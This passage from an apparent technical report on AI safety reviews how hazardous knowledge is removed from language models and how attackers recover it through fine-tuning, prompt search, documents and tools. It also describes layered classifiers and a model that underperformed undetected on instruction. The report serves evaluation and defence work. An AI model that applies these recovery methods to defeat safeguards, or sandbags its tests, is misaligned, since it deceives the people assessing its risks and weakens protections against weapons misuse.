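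They then proved that an attacker who understands the defence can defeat it. Let $M$ be the largest factor by which any layer stretches its input, and $n$ the number of layers. An attacker can reduce the largest factor to $M^{1/j}$ by adding at most $(j-1)n$ layers to spread out the stretching. If the defender has set $M$ at 10,000, the attacker can bring it down to 10 with about four times as many layers as the original model. If the defender squares $M$ to 100 million, the attacker needs about eight times as many layers as the original, which is only double the previous number.

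A model four times larger would deter many casual users but not a government or a well-funded criminal group. Rosati and colleagues therefore present such methods as protection against accidents and casual misuse. Even for that purpose, SpecDef has a drawback: it also blocks harmless fine-tuning, and many people download open models to fine-tune them.

The theorem covers defences that work by slowing training. It doesn't rule out deleting the knowledge. Rosati and colleagues conclude that future work needs methods that don't rely on controlling the speed of learning.

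### Testing the newer defences

A defence can look strong when it is tested with an attack it was built to resist. A more demanding test uses an adaptive attacker, who knows how the defence works and changes the attack accordingly. The defences published since February have been only partly tested this way.

In November, Nguyen and colleagues introduced BECON, which combines sharper curvature with an attempt to flatten the loss around the released weights, so that each step of harmful training achieves little. They measured effectiveness as one minus the model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions. After fine-tuning on 60 samples from the forget set, NPO scored 0.64 with BECON and 0.37 without it.

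The model with NPO alone answered 63% of the questions correctly, about as many as the original Zephyr-7B, while the model with BECON answered 36%. The difference is large, but the attacker in this experiment used only one learning rate.

Nguyen and colleagues did vary the attacker's settings in a separate experiment that tested whether fine-tuning could make a model comply with harmful requests. At the lowest learning rate, about 1% of the BECON model's answers were harmful. At ten times that rate the figure was 34%, and at 100 times it was 55%, about the same as for TAR. Longer fine-tuning also weakened the defence. They say that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it. Varying the settings in the same way would probably weaken the result on hazardous biology too, though the compliance experiment can't show by how much.

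Li, Li and colleagues tested their method by fine-tuning the unlearned model on a random fifth of the forget set. A model with 3 billion weights improved only from 30.9% to 31.5% on hazardous biology. But even a model unlearned with plain gradient ascent gained less than six points under the same attack, so the attack can't have been very strong. They also tested an earlier method, ELM, on a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, which scored 41% after the attack. Rosati and colleagues got a similar model unlearned with ELM past 60%, usually in a few dozen steps. The experiments weren't identical, but the gap is big enough to cast doubt on the attack that Li, Li and colleagues used.

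Xiao and colleagues come closest to a proper adaptive test. They first used Deeb and Roger's held-out facts. The best version of their method, which also filters the weight updates, kept nearly all of the model's general knowledge:

| Score on held-out facts | After unlearning | After fine-tuning on the other facts |
|---|---|---|
| **Biology, RMU** | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| **Biology, the new method** | 22.8% | 26.4% |
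| **Cyber, RMU** | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| **Cyber, the new method** | 25.9% | 31.6% |

They then designed an attack in which the attacker has a copy of the original model and trains the unlearned one to reproduce its activations. Gradient ascent failed completely under this attack, but the model unlearned with the new method scored only 28.0% on the held-out facts in biology and 28.7% in cyber. The test is generous to the attacker, because a real attacker who had the original model would have no reason to bother with the unlearned one.

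These are the most encouraging results for unlearning so far. However, the held-out fifths had only about 29 of the 144 biology questions and 41 of the 203 cyber questions, and the models had no more than 9 billion weights. The same team built the defence and chose the attack, so an outside team with a reason to break the method might find something its inventors missed. The assessor would have to decide how large a budget to give that team.

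### Distilling the unlearned model into a fresh one

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested unlearning by training a model to imitate a second model that had never seen the hazardous material. A few steps of fine-tuning still brought the unwanted capability back, even though this method ought to be as good as unlearning can get. A model can evidently learn to produce almost the right outputs while keeping the unwanted knowledge.

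After unlearning, a model's outputs no longer reveal the hazardous knowledge, but its weights may still contain it. Researchers therefore used distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. When the teacher is the unlearned model, a student that starts with fresh weights learns only from those outputs and has no hidden knowledge for an attacker to uncover.

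The drawback is that a student that starts from nothing has to learn language, science and programming again, which takes much of the computing that unlearning was meant to save. Lee and colleagues' compromise, called UNDO, starts the student as a copy of the unlearned model and adds random noise to its weights. The noise damages everything the model has learned, including the hidden knowledge, and distillation then restores the abilities the teacher still shows. More noise makes the removal more durable but requires more computing for the repair, so the developer can choose how much computing to use for robustness.

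Lee and colleagues tested UNDO on small models. It gave a better balance of compute and robustness than earlier methods on artificial language and arithmetic tasks, and made unlearning more robust on WMDP. Nobody can yet say how much noise a frontier model would need, or whether distillation would restore all the skills the model had gained from months of reinforcement learning. The student can also learn hazardous answers from the teacher if unlearning leaves gaps and the teacher sometimes gives such answers.

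Distillation is also unlikely to help much with exploit writing, because the student still learns to program from the teacher. For biology, though, the method might fit into work developers already do, since companies often distil a large model into a smaller one that costs less to run. A developer under a halt could apply unlearning to the large model, distil it, and submit the smaller model to the assessor while the original stayed offline.

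## Testing whether the capability can be recovered

A developer that has filtered a model's training data or applied unlearning will probably submit the model with a low score on WMDP or a similar benchmark. The assessor then has to find out whether the capability is still in the weights and how much an attacker would have to spend to recover it. Even complete deletion of a subject offers little protection once the weights are public if an attacker can teach it to the model again for a few hundred dollars.

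### An acceptance test in six steps

The assessor can start with the cheapest tests and stop if the model fails one:

1. **Ask the model directly.** The assessor asks benchmark questions and private ones, with all outside filters switched off. A run of correct answers shows that the model has the knowledge. Poor answers show much less, because the model may simply be refusing.
2. **Have experts prompt it.** Specialists reword the questions, split tasks into harmless-looking parts and run programs that search for effective prompts. If they succeed, an ordinary customer might too. If they fail, they have shown only that they found no way in during the time they had.
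3. **Fine-tune it on unrelated text.** The assessor trains the model briefly on something like encyclopedia articles and repeats the questions. A large jump in the score is strong evidence that the knowledge never left the weights. If the score stays low, customers are unlikely to undo the removal by accident, but a deliberate attack may still work.
4. **Fine-tune it on hostile material.** The assessor trains the model on the removed subject, with several learning rates and growing budgets, and notes when the capability returns. This measures the cost of an attack. It doesn't show whether the training uncovered old knowledge or taught it afresh, although holding back some of the removed facts helps to separate the two.
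5. **Use reinforcement learning with tools.** The assessor gives the model a web browser or a computer terminal and rewards it for completing relevant tasks. This comes closest to what a well-funded attacker would do, and it tests skill as well as knowledge. It is also expensive, depends heavily on the engineers, and produces a dangerous model that the assessor has to keep isolated.
6. **Compare the results.** The assessor runs the same attacks on an untreated version of the model, to see how much the removal achieved, and tests models that attackers can already get, to see how much a release would add. Neither comparison shows that the remaining capability is safe.

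Direct questions aren't enough to test whether a capability can be recovered. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored zero on a set of long questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI trained it further, it scored higher than human experts.

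The assessor also needs to know which version is under test. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risk, tested several versions of one OpenAI model, including one with no biological safeguards (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). It found that an early version without the outside classifiers rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every one.

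The ideal untreated comparison would be a model trained from scratch without the hazardous material. Shankar and colleagues point out that this is too expensive for modern language models, so an assessor will usually have to use the original model and smaller experiments instead.

Testers need to check general ability at every step, because an attack that restores hazardous answers but wrecks the model's reasoning gains the attacker little. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit of standard attacks, measures harmfulness and general ability together for this reason.

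Models trained on filtered data should undergo the fine-tuning tests too. The AI company Scale and its research partners found that knowledge filtered out of open biology models may persist in their hidden layers, where common techniques can recover it.

### Changing the weights of a model that will stay private

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that testers should run fine-tuning attacks even on private models, whose weights customers usually can't alter. No tester can try every prompt, so a model might give worse answers than any that prompting produces. Altering the weights allows for this uncertainty by putting the capability's removal under more stress than customers are likely to, just as structural engineers design buildings for far heavier loads than they expect.

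Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. They saved copies at different stages and added one published model, for a total of 65 models to attack. They used five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering, which changes a model's weights or activations. The table gives their results for the original model and for the best version from each of four methods.

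| Score on hazardous biology questions | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| **Circuit breaking** | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| **RMU** | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| **ELM** | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| **TAR** | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Prompting raised the circuit-breaking model's score by only two points, but tampering raised it by 40, so an assessor who tried only prompts would have passed the model. None of the fine-tuning attacks took more than 16 training steps or 128 examples, and for six of the eight methods a single step recovered more than 25 points. TAR was the most resistant, but it left the model barely able to hold a conversation.

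Che and colleagues used two main kinds of hostile fine-tuning. The more successful one matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK's AI Security Institute then contributed a private prompt attack that the researchers building the defences couldn't see, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65.

Fine-tuning therefore usually recovers at least as much as prompts could, including prompts that nobody has invented yet. The five exceptions show that this isn't guaranteed, and the experiment only tested models derived from the same small original. Still, a serious fine-tuning attack that fails gives an assessor much better grounds for confidence than a month of failed jailbreaks.

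A successful attack is harder to interpret. It proves that the removal was incomplete, but customers of a private model may never find a prompt that recovers the capability. Fine-tuning on harmless text gives some indication of whether they could, because it tended to work best on the models that were also most vulnerable to prompts.

Fine-tuning tests also reveal little about how well restrictions work. A model restricted by refusals and classifiers still has the capability, so fine-tuning will almost always recover it, and the result won't show whether the classifiers can stop a customer from using it.

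### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, which it released in August 2025, is the fullest precedent for the later steps. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) said they knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported a hostile fine-tuning test before release.

OpenAI imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. Wallace and colleagues simulated this attacker using the company's own reinforcement-learning system, a procedure they called malicious fine-tuning.

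They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell almost to zero, and it kept its general abilities after they adjusted the settings. This part of the threat was realistic, since CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe* reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed have appeared since its release.

For biology, Wallace and colleagues trained the model to use a web browser while answering specialist questions. The training material included public datasets, questions developed with biosecurity experts, and exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. They then tested the model on practical laboratory knowledge, troubleshooting and the stages of creating a biological threat.

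The fine-tuned gpt-oss was compared mainly with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its High threshold. It beat a version of o3 without refusals by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. It was also much worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. On four other tests run with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average.

The fine-tuned version was generally stronger than other open models, though often by very little. It roughly matched Kimi K2 on practical knowledge and was slightly better than DeepSeek R1 at finding errors in protocols. It clearly led on troubleshooting questions based on unpublished protocols. In SecureBio's tests, it beat DeepSeek R1 with a browser by roughly three to five points.

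**For cyber,** they gave the model a terminal and 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are exercises in breaking into deliberately vulnerable programs. Its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. The model didn't beat o3 on any of the cyber tests. In simulated networks, where an attacker has to chain many actions together, neither model succeeded without hints.

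The cyber training had few ways to improve the model's performance. Gpt-oss never refused the cyber tasks, so removing refusals didn't help, and browsing helped with only 4% of them. Most failures came from poor time management, mistakes with tools and giving up too early. Repeated attempts would have helped, but Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but would be risky for someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

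OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capability already available but would not substantially advance the frontier. The study contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

That conclusion seems reasonable for the time. Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the rival open models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. But they acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, so a better attacker might have got more capability out of the model. OpenAI was also testing a product it wanted to release, although SecureBio's involvement provided some outside evidence.

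The study also offers a useful way to check whether removal worked. For gpt-oss, OpenAI had filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved the text from several biology-related datasets. It had not done the same halving for o4-mini, a model of similar general ability. Wallace and colleagues trained both models to stop refusing, then compared them, and the two did about equally well on biology. The halving had evidently achieved little, which a low score for gpt-oss alone could not have shown.

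All the models in the comparison are now far behind newer ones. By September 2026, OpenAI had judged that Astra met its Critical threshold for cyber capability, two levels above its rating for o3. Among open models, Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched Mythos 5 on simulated networks, a kind of test on which gpt-oss scored zero. Weak general agentic skill (the ability to use tools and keep working through a long task) held gpt-oss back, and newer models are much stronger at this. The finding that cyber fine-tuning adds little may therefore no longer hold.

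The relative standard has since become looser. A developer could now publish a model much more dangerous than gpt-oss and truthfully say that it doesn't advance the frontier. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could reach a high level of risk without any one of them standing out. An assessor should therefore report the model's absolute level of capability as well as how it compares with the frontier.

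### What an attack would cost

A standard estimate of the computing needed to train a model is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ is the number of weights that the model uses for each token, and $D$ is the number of tokens in the training text. Some large models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token. The weights in use are the active parameters, and only they count towards $N$.

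O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models, which had 6.9 billion weights, by training them on about 300 million tokens of biology text. This took about $6 \times (6.9 \times 10^9) \times (3 \times 10^8)$, or $1.2 \times 10^{19}$, operations. A GPU, the type of chip that trains most AI models, might perform $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second in practice. The table gives the time and cost of this attack, and of training a model with 100 billion active parameters on the same amount of text, assuming that a GPU rents for $3 an hour.

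| | 6.9 billion weights | 100 billion active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| **Operations** | $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ | $1.8 \times 10^{20}$ |
| **Time on one GPU** | Under 9 hours | 125 hours |
| **Rental cost** | About $26 | About $375 |

The larger model wouldn't fit on one GPU, but the total GPU time would be similar if the attacker spread the work over many. With 64 GPUs, the attack would take about two hours.

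Nobody knows how many tokens an attacker would need at that scale. The 300 million tokens didn't restore the knowledge even in O'Brien and colleagues' small models, so the number could be higher, or it could be lower because larger models may learn more from each example. Results also may not carry over between types of model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that filtering worked well on models of proteins but was not necessarily durable against fine-tuning.

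The uncertainty matters less because computing is so cheap relative to the possible harm. If the larger model needed 100 times as much text, training it would still cost less than $40,000. OpenAI's hypothetical attacker, with a million dollars, could train it on about 800 billion tokens, which is more than O'Brien and colleagues used to pretrain each of their models.

O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing power is a weak barrier, since anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands. They argue that good hazardous data is the scarce input. Their attack used documents that Li and colleagues had gathered for WMDP, a project that cost more than $200,000. They suggest that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help to build a comparable collection, and that dangerous material would be harder to assemble than a harmless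 stand-in.

This is a good argument, but it doesn't cover every case. An attacker doesn't need hazardous data if the knowledge is still in the weights, as Łucki and colleagues showed with ten unrelated examples. Cyber attackers can practise on public challenges, which a computer can mark. Even in biology, an attacker may be able to get another model to write some of the exercises, as Wallace and colleagues did with o3. But some of OpenAI's other datasets took more expertise to build than a novice has.

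Scarce data therefore protects best against novices who want to teach biology to a model that never learned it. Casper and colleagues, including the two researchers who led O'Brien's study, say it is unclear how much of a bottleneck the data is. An assessor could learn more by giving the attacking team a budget for data as well as computing, and recording what the team spent on each.

### How test results mislead

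**Multiple-choice questions** can exaggerate recovery. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a search program to find a string of text that improved an unlearned model's answers on hazardous biology. The model scored 53.9% when they looked only at which letter it preferred, but 26.3%, barely above chance, when it had to write out an answer. The string had made the model better at picking letters, with little sign that it could use the knowledge.

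Some fine-tuning results have the same weakness. After fine-tuning, models unlearned with NPO recovered more when Feng and colleagues scored the answer letters than when they scored the text of the answers. Earlier reports that NPO collapses after a little fine-tuning may therefore overstate what an attacker gets. An assessor should test in several formats, including open-ended questions, because an attacker wants instructions rather than answers to multiple-choice questions.

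**A test can also teach the material** it is supposed to detect. The attack by Łucki and colleagues put 100 tokens, chosen from a vocabulary of about 32,000, in front of each question. Feng and colleagues calculated that such a prompt can hold about 1,500 bits, which is slightly more than the 1,430 or so needed to store enough answers to score 55% on WMDP's biology questions.

This calculation shows only that the answers could have fitted, so Feng and colleagues trained a copy of a small model until it had memorised the test, then used that copy to search for a string. Putting the string before the questions raised the score of the original model, which had not memorised the test, from 39.9% to 53.8%.

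Fine-tuning can also improve a model's score on facts left out of the training data, even when they look unrelated to the facts in it. Feng and colleagues tested this with questions about invented authors, using a model that predated the questions and so couldn't have learned the answers. Training it on questions about some of these authors improved its score on questions about the others, presumably because the questions shared patterns. Testers who hold back facts should therefore run the same attack on a model that never learned the subject. If that model improves too, the original model's improvement isn't evidence of hidden knowledge.

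Feng and colleagues recommend setting an "injection budget", a limit on how much information the attack may supply. This limit makes sense when testing whether the developer deleted the material. It would be a mistake when estimating how much effort an attack would take, because a real attacker has no such limit and doesn't care whether the model retained the material or learned it during the attack.

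**Weak attackers** create the opposite problem by making a fragile removal look strong. An attack can be weak because its learning rate is badly chosen, as Rosati and colleagues' tests of TAR showed, or because it ends too soon. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) kept the settings of their attack fixed and trained for longer. They tested six defences on four open models at three learning rates, for 72 runs in all.

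In every run, the model was more harmful at the end than at the start. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, all six defended models finished almost exactly as harmful as an undefended one. The best result came from a defence called VAA, which kept one model's harmfulness low throughout, but that model was already much less capable than the undefended version before the attack.

Most of these defences protect refusals instead of removing knowledge, so the figures don't transfer directly to a filtered or unlearned model, but the method does. Zloczower and colleagues advise testers to track harmfulness and ability as the attack continues, and to attack an undefended model in the same way. If a curve is still rising when the budget runs out, a longer attack would have got further.

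Casper and colleagues found a similar gap between the results that developers of defences report and those that other researchers get. Developers often report that their models withstand thousands of hostile examples or more, but when other researchers attack, the best defences withstand only several hundred training steps. Most testers also use only fine-tuning, though an attacker could delete some of the weights or merge the model with another one.

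**A model may underperform on purpose.** OpenAI found that Astra could do this undetected when testers instructed it to. This is a particular problem when testing whether a capability has been removed, because testers expect a low score.

A score well below chance is one warning sign that a model may retain the capability. In Rosati and colleagues' tests, a model unlearned with ELM scored 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing, before fine-tuning raised its score past 60%. Such a model may be recognising the right answers and avoiding them, although always choosing the same letter could also produce a low score. Nothing suggests that this model was being deceptive, but deliberate underperformance might produce a similar result.

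Fine-tuning on correct answers is a better check than further questioning, because it makes those answers more likely whether or not the model was holding back. Reinforcement learning is less dependable because it can only reward good answers that the model produces. Both methods become difficult when the model is more capable than the testers, who may have no correct answers to train on and may be unable to recognise one. The assessor would then be safer assuming that the treated model can do whatever the untreated version could.

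## Recovery through documents, search and tools

A model can usually use a removed fact if the fact is in its context, so an attacker doesn't have to put it back into the model's weights. One conversation may be all the attacker needs.

### How a model uses facts it never learned

Suppose a user attaches a memo saying that a company's Leeds office will close on 4 May, then asks when the office closes. No model learned this date in training. As the model processes the question, each layer combines the activations for the question with those for related words earlier in the text, which carries the date from the memo into the answer. The weights control how the layers do this, and they don't change. In training, the model learned a general skill of finding and using information in text, and this skill also works on papers about viruses.

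Removing a subject from a model's knowledge doesn't remove the model's ability to use information it is given. A developer can't remove that ability without leaving the model unable to summarise a report or follow instructions.

The user can paste text into the model's context, or the software around the model can search an archive and insert matching passages automatically, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. *Practical Assessment of Agentic Systems in Acoustics* (2026) distinguishes this method from a model working as an agent, which runs its own searches and decides which results to read. The result of each action also goes back into the agent's context, so it can try something, read the error message and try again.

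### Why better deletion doesn't help

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, use that title word for giving a model knowledge through its context that it has lost or never had. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Some knowledge is basic, and the rest builds on it. In their example, a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops.
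2. A developer who wants a model that can't discuss tigers deletes the concept of a tiger. "Big" and "striped" have to stay, because the model needs them for zebras.
3. A user tells the model that some word means a big, striped cat. The model can now reason about tigers, whatever the user calls them.
4. A perfect deletion would produce a model equivalent to one that had never met a tiger in training. The user could explain tigers to that model just as easily, so a better unlearning method wouldn't solve the problem.
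5. The developer therefore also has to check what goes into the model and what comes out, to catch attempts to put the concept back.

In symbols, let $M$ be the original model, $\hat{M}$ the model after deletion, $x$ a question about the deleted material and $c$ the text the user adds. The claim is that for some $c$,

$$\hat{M}(c + x) \approx M(x)$$

Shumailov and colleagues ran no experiments. How practical this kind of recovery is depends heavily on how long $c$ has to be. One sentence is enough to describe a tiger, but a hazardous task might take hundreds of pages, which the user would have to find and the model would have to understand all at once. Shumailov and colleagues accept that a description alone isn't enough for some tasks. Their argument shows that removal can't replace control over inputs and outputs, but not how much work removal adds for an attacker.

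They don't regard filtering inputs and outputs as a complete answer either. An attacker can split a harmful task into questions that each look innocent. A malicious user may also learn from refusals which chemical recipes are worth pursuing.

### The open-book test

O'Brien and colleagues ran an "open-book" test of this kind of recovery, giving their filtered models 1,000 questions, each with the abstract of its source paper. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write questions that an expert could answer without the paper, but that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it.

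Both the filtered and unfiltered models did well, which is unsurprising because the abstracts made the questions easy. The test shows that a model can find an answer in a text about a subject it wasn't trained on. Using what it has read to plan or troubleshoot an experiment would be much harder.

Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models largely prevented them from answering correctly, even when the text they were given contained the answer. Circuit breaking acts on the model's activations whether the information comes from the weights or from an attachment, whereas data filtering can't block information supplied after training. But circuit breaking would presumably also stop a virologist from getting help with her own paper.

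Like every other defence the researchers tested, this one failed when they fine-tuned the models before supplying the abstracts, presumably because fine-tuning undid the circuit breaking and let the models process the text normally. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can both fine-tune it and supply the abstracts, but a customer who can only send text to a private model can't fine-tune it unless the developer sells that service.

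### Models that do their own searching

In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) made their models look for the right page, whereas O'Brien and colleagues had supplied it. They used NPO to make a Qwen model with 4 billion weights unlearn facts about famous people and, separately, about the Harry Potter books. They then gave it tools such as web search. A higher score in the table means more of the targeted knowledge appeared in the answers.

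| | Original model | Unlearned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Famous people, no tools** | 57.7 | 44.6 | 13.1 |
| **Famous people, with tools** | 74.6 | 68.6 | 6.0 |
| **Harry Potter, no tools** | 37.9 | 9.7 | 28.2 |
| **Harry Potter, with tools** | 43.3 | 29.8 | 13.5 |

On famous people, the unlearned model with tools scored higher than the original model without them. The last column matters more to an assessor because it shows how much difference removal makes when both models have the same tools. Giving both models tools cut the gap between them by about half on each subject. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and the Harry Potter books, the gap fell from 7.7 points to 2.0.

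Celebrities and best-selling novels are among the easiest subjects to look up, so tools would probably restore less of a model's knowledge of a subject whose best sources are obscure or restricted.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to discourage the model from looking up the removed subjects or repeating what it found. This lowered the scores with tools to 47.5 on famous people and 15.8 on Harry Potter. The improvement is substantial, but this second stage restricts the capability rather than removing it, since the model can still read and use the information. Chen, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the model may still leak answers when a search result is explicit. They also assume an attacker who chooses the prompts and tools but doesn't fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning could well undo this training, as it undoes other refusals.

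Many agents also keep a memory of old messages, summaries and retrieved documents between conversations. A hazardous document supplied once may therefore remain available later, and deleting the original may leave a summary behind. Barez and colleagues point out that most tests examine a model right after unlearning and reveal little about what happens over long use.

In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) added a memory to models that had unlearned facts about fictional authors. Scores on the removed facts rose in five of six cases. However, their description of the experiment is inconsistent about whether the memory contained those facts, so the rise may not be recovery.

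In their experiment, search had the opposite effect from the one Chen, Liu and colleagues found. It lowered the average score on the removed facts from 29.7 to 12.9, but it also lowered the score on facts the models were supposed to keep, from 34.9 to 17.3. One of the two models often returned an empty answer. These small models seem to have been bad at using the search tool, which would make them look as if they had forgotten. An assessor should check that a model can use its tools on permitted subjects before drawing conclusions from its failure on forbidden ones.

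The assessor also has to decide which sources the model can reach. Wallace and colleagues describe how OpenAI blocked certain websites when it tested models with browsers on laboratory protocols, so that the models couldn't look up the answers. Blocking those sites makes sense for measuring what a model can work out. To measure recovery, the assessor should repeat the test with the sites available, because an attacker would use them.

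### Piecing together a censored fact

A filter can also fail without any help from the user if the remaining training documents contain enough hints about what was removed. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could combine such hints. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements giving the distance or direction between places with made-up names, such as "City 50337", and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. No statement identified the place. Afterwards, with none of the statements in its context, the model could identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about its country and food.

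In other tasks, models trained on the results of single coin flips worked out whether the coin was biased, and models trained only on examples of a mathematical function's inputs and outputs wrote down the function. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task used to compare them. GPT-3.5 did worse when it was given up to 200 of the training examples in context instead of being trained on them, though the researchers didn't let it reason in writing. The models seem to make these inferences during training, which leaves no written reasoning to monitor.

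*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes a related experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that a fictional chatbot speaks German. When they later prompted the model to respond as that chatbot, it answered in German. A filter that screens only for worked examples of a hazardous task could therefore miss plain descriptions that teach the same thing.

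Reconstructing weapons knowledge would be much harder than this. GPT-3.5 had already learned a great deal about Paris and only had to connect a new label to it, using about 5,000 relevant statements. A filtered model would have to infer something that appears nowhere in its training data, from hints that nobody had collected for it. Many results in biology come from experiments and can't be inferred this way. Treutlein and colleagues also found the ability unreliable, especially when smaller models had to learn complex structures.

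O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models offer some reassurance. They didn't score above chance when they couldn't see the answer options, as they should have if they had inferred much of the missing biology from the remaining documents. But those models were small and weak at reasoning, and Casper and colleagues still consider it an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from harmless data that has passed a filter.

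### How much protection remains

Supplied documents help only an attacker who can find and recognise the right ones. A novice may not know which technical terms to search for or how to tell a sound method from a flawed one. A filtered model is probably worse at both than an unfiltered one, because it also lacks the background knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues' argument that people could use the search tool themselves applies best to attackers who already know what to look for and need the least help.

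Using new material is also harder than finding an answer in it. *CL-bench* (2026) measures this with 1,899 realistic tasks in which a model must learn something new from the supplied text and apply it. The best model in the original results, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of them. Developers have released much stronger models since, so the figure is a poor guide to current models. The result still shows why the near-trivial questions in the open-book test can't establish how useful a stack of papers would be to an attacker.

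Some laboratory skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and may never write it down. An attacker can't get unwritten skill from supplied documents or search, but an attacker with an unfiltered model would face much the same limit, since the training data doesn't contain the skill either. An applicant therefore shouldn't count this limit as a benefit of removal.

As models improve, the attacker has to do less of the work. A model that searches well can find the technical terms, compare sources, notice when two methods conflict and explain the difficult parts. Developers are trying to improve these abilities because researchers and office workers want them. The same filter may therefore protect less in a more capable model, even if it keeps out the same facts. An assessor can measure this by giving a filtered model and an unfiltered one the same tools and checking how much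 their performance still differs.

Access to documents and tools will probably make removal less effective for cyber capabilities first. Security researchers publish detailed accounts of software flaws so that others can fix them, and an agent can run its code, read the result and correct its mistakes within seconds. Biology experiments take much longer and need equipment and someone to carry them out, so removal should remain more effective in biology, at least while a person has to do the laboratory work.

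A model's ability to use supplied documents can also help a developer who keeps the weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest training a model without dual-use knowledge and connecting it to a database of that knowledge only for trusted users. Someone who stole the weights would not get the database, which is an advantage over proposals to keep a second, unfiltered model for approved users. The developer would still need to check what other users paste in, because they could supply their own documents.

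## Keeping the capability and restricting its use

A developer that runs a model only on its own servers can check every request and every answer, so it can leave a hazardous capability in the model and try to block people who would misuse it. No single check is reliable enough for this, so Anthropic and OpenAI both use several.

### The path of one request

Suppose a customer of Claude Opus 5 uploads a browser's source code, points to a known flaw and asks for a working exploit. Anthropic lets Opus 5 find flaws in source code but not write exploits for them, so its safeguards should stop this request:

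1. Opus 5 may refuse, because Anthropic trained it to decline harmful requests.
2. As Opus 5 processes the conversation, a probe (a very small detector) checks its activations for signs of harm.
3. If the probe flags the conversation, a separate language model trained as a classifier examines it too. The two verdicts together determine whether to block the request, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.
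4. In Anthropic's own apps, a blocked request goes to an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8, which answers instead. Anthropic calls this fallback.
5. Anthropic can later look for patterns of misuse that no single conversation would reveal.

The second and third steps follow a design from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which was developed to stop models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's earlier system had one classifier for the prompt and another that saw only the answer, and attackers found ways to make the prompt and the answer each look harmless on its own. The newer design checks the answer together with the conversation that led to it.

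A large classifier that reads everything is expensive, so the probe does the first screening. It costs almost nothing because the model has already calculated the activations. At each token $t$, the probe estimates the probability of harm as

$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot \psi_t + b)$$

where $\psi_t$ is the list of activations, $w$ is a list of weights that the probe learned from labelled conversations, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. During training, the researchers average the score over several neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word doesn't make a conversation look dangerous.

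A false alarm from the probe only leads to a second check, so the developer can make the probe very sensitive. The finished system used less than a fortieth as much computing power as a single large classifier. In a trial on Anthropic's real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the company's first system.

The fallback model determines how much help a blocked user can still get. On cyber tasks, Anthropic found that Fable 5 with fallback performs about as well as Opus 4.8. When Opus 5 came out in July, Anthropic began sending Fable 5's blocked biology requests to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8, according to *Introducing Claude Opus 5*. This gave these users a more capable model, although Fable 5 itself had not changed. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, so it needs its own classifiers.

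Fallback can also confuse evaluators. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switch only in a separate log, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had answered. Most evaluators used Fable 5 through the API, the interface for software developers, where a flagged request got no answer unless they had turned fallback on.

### What a refusal rate measures

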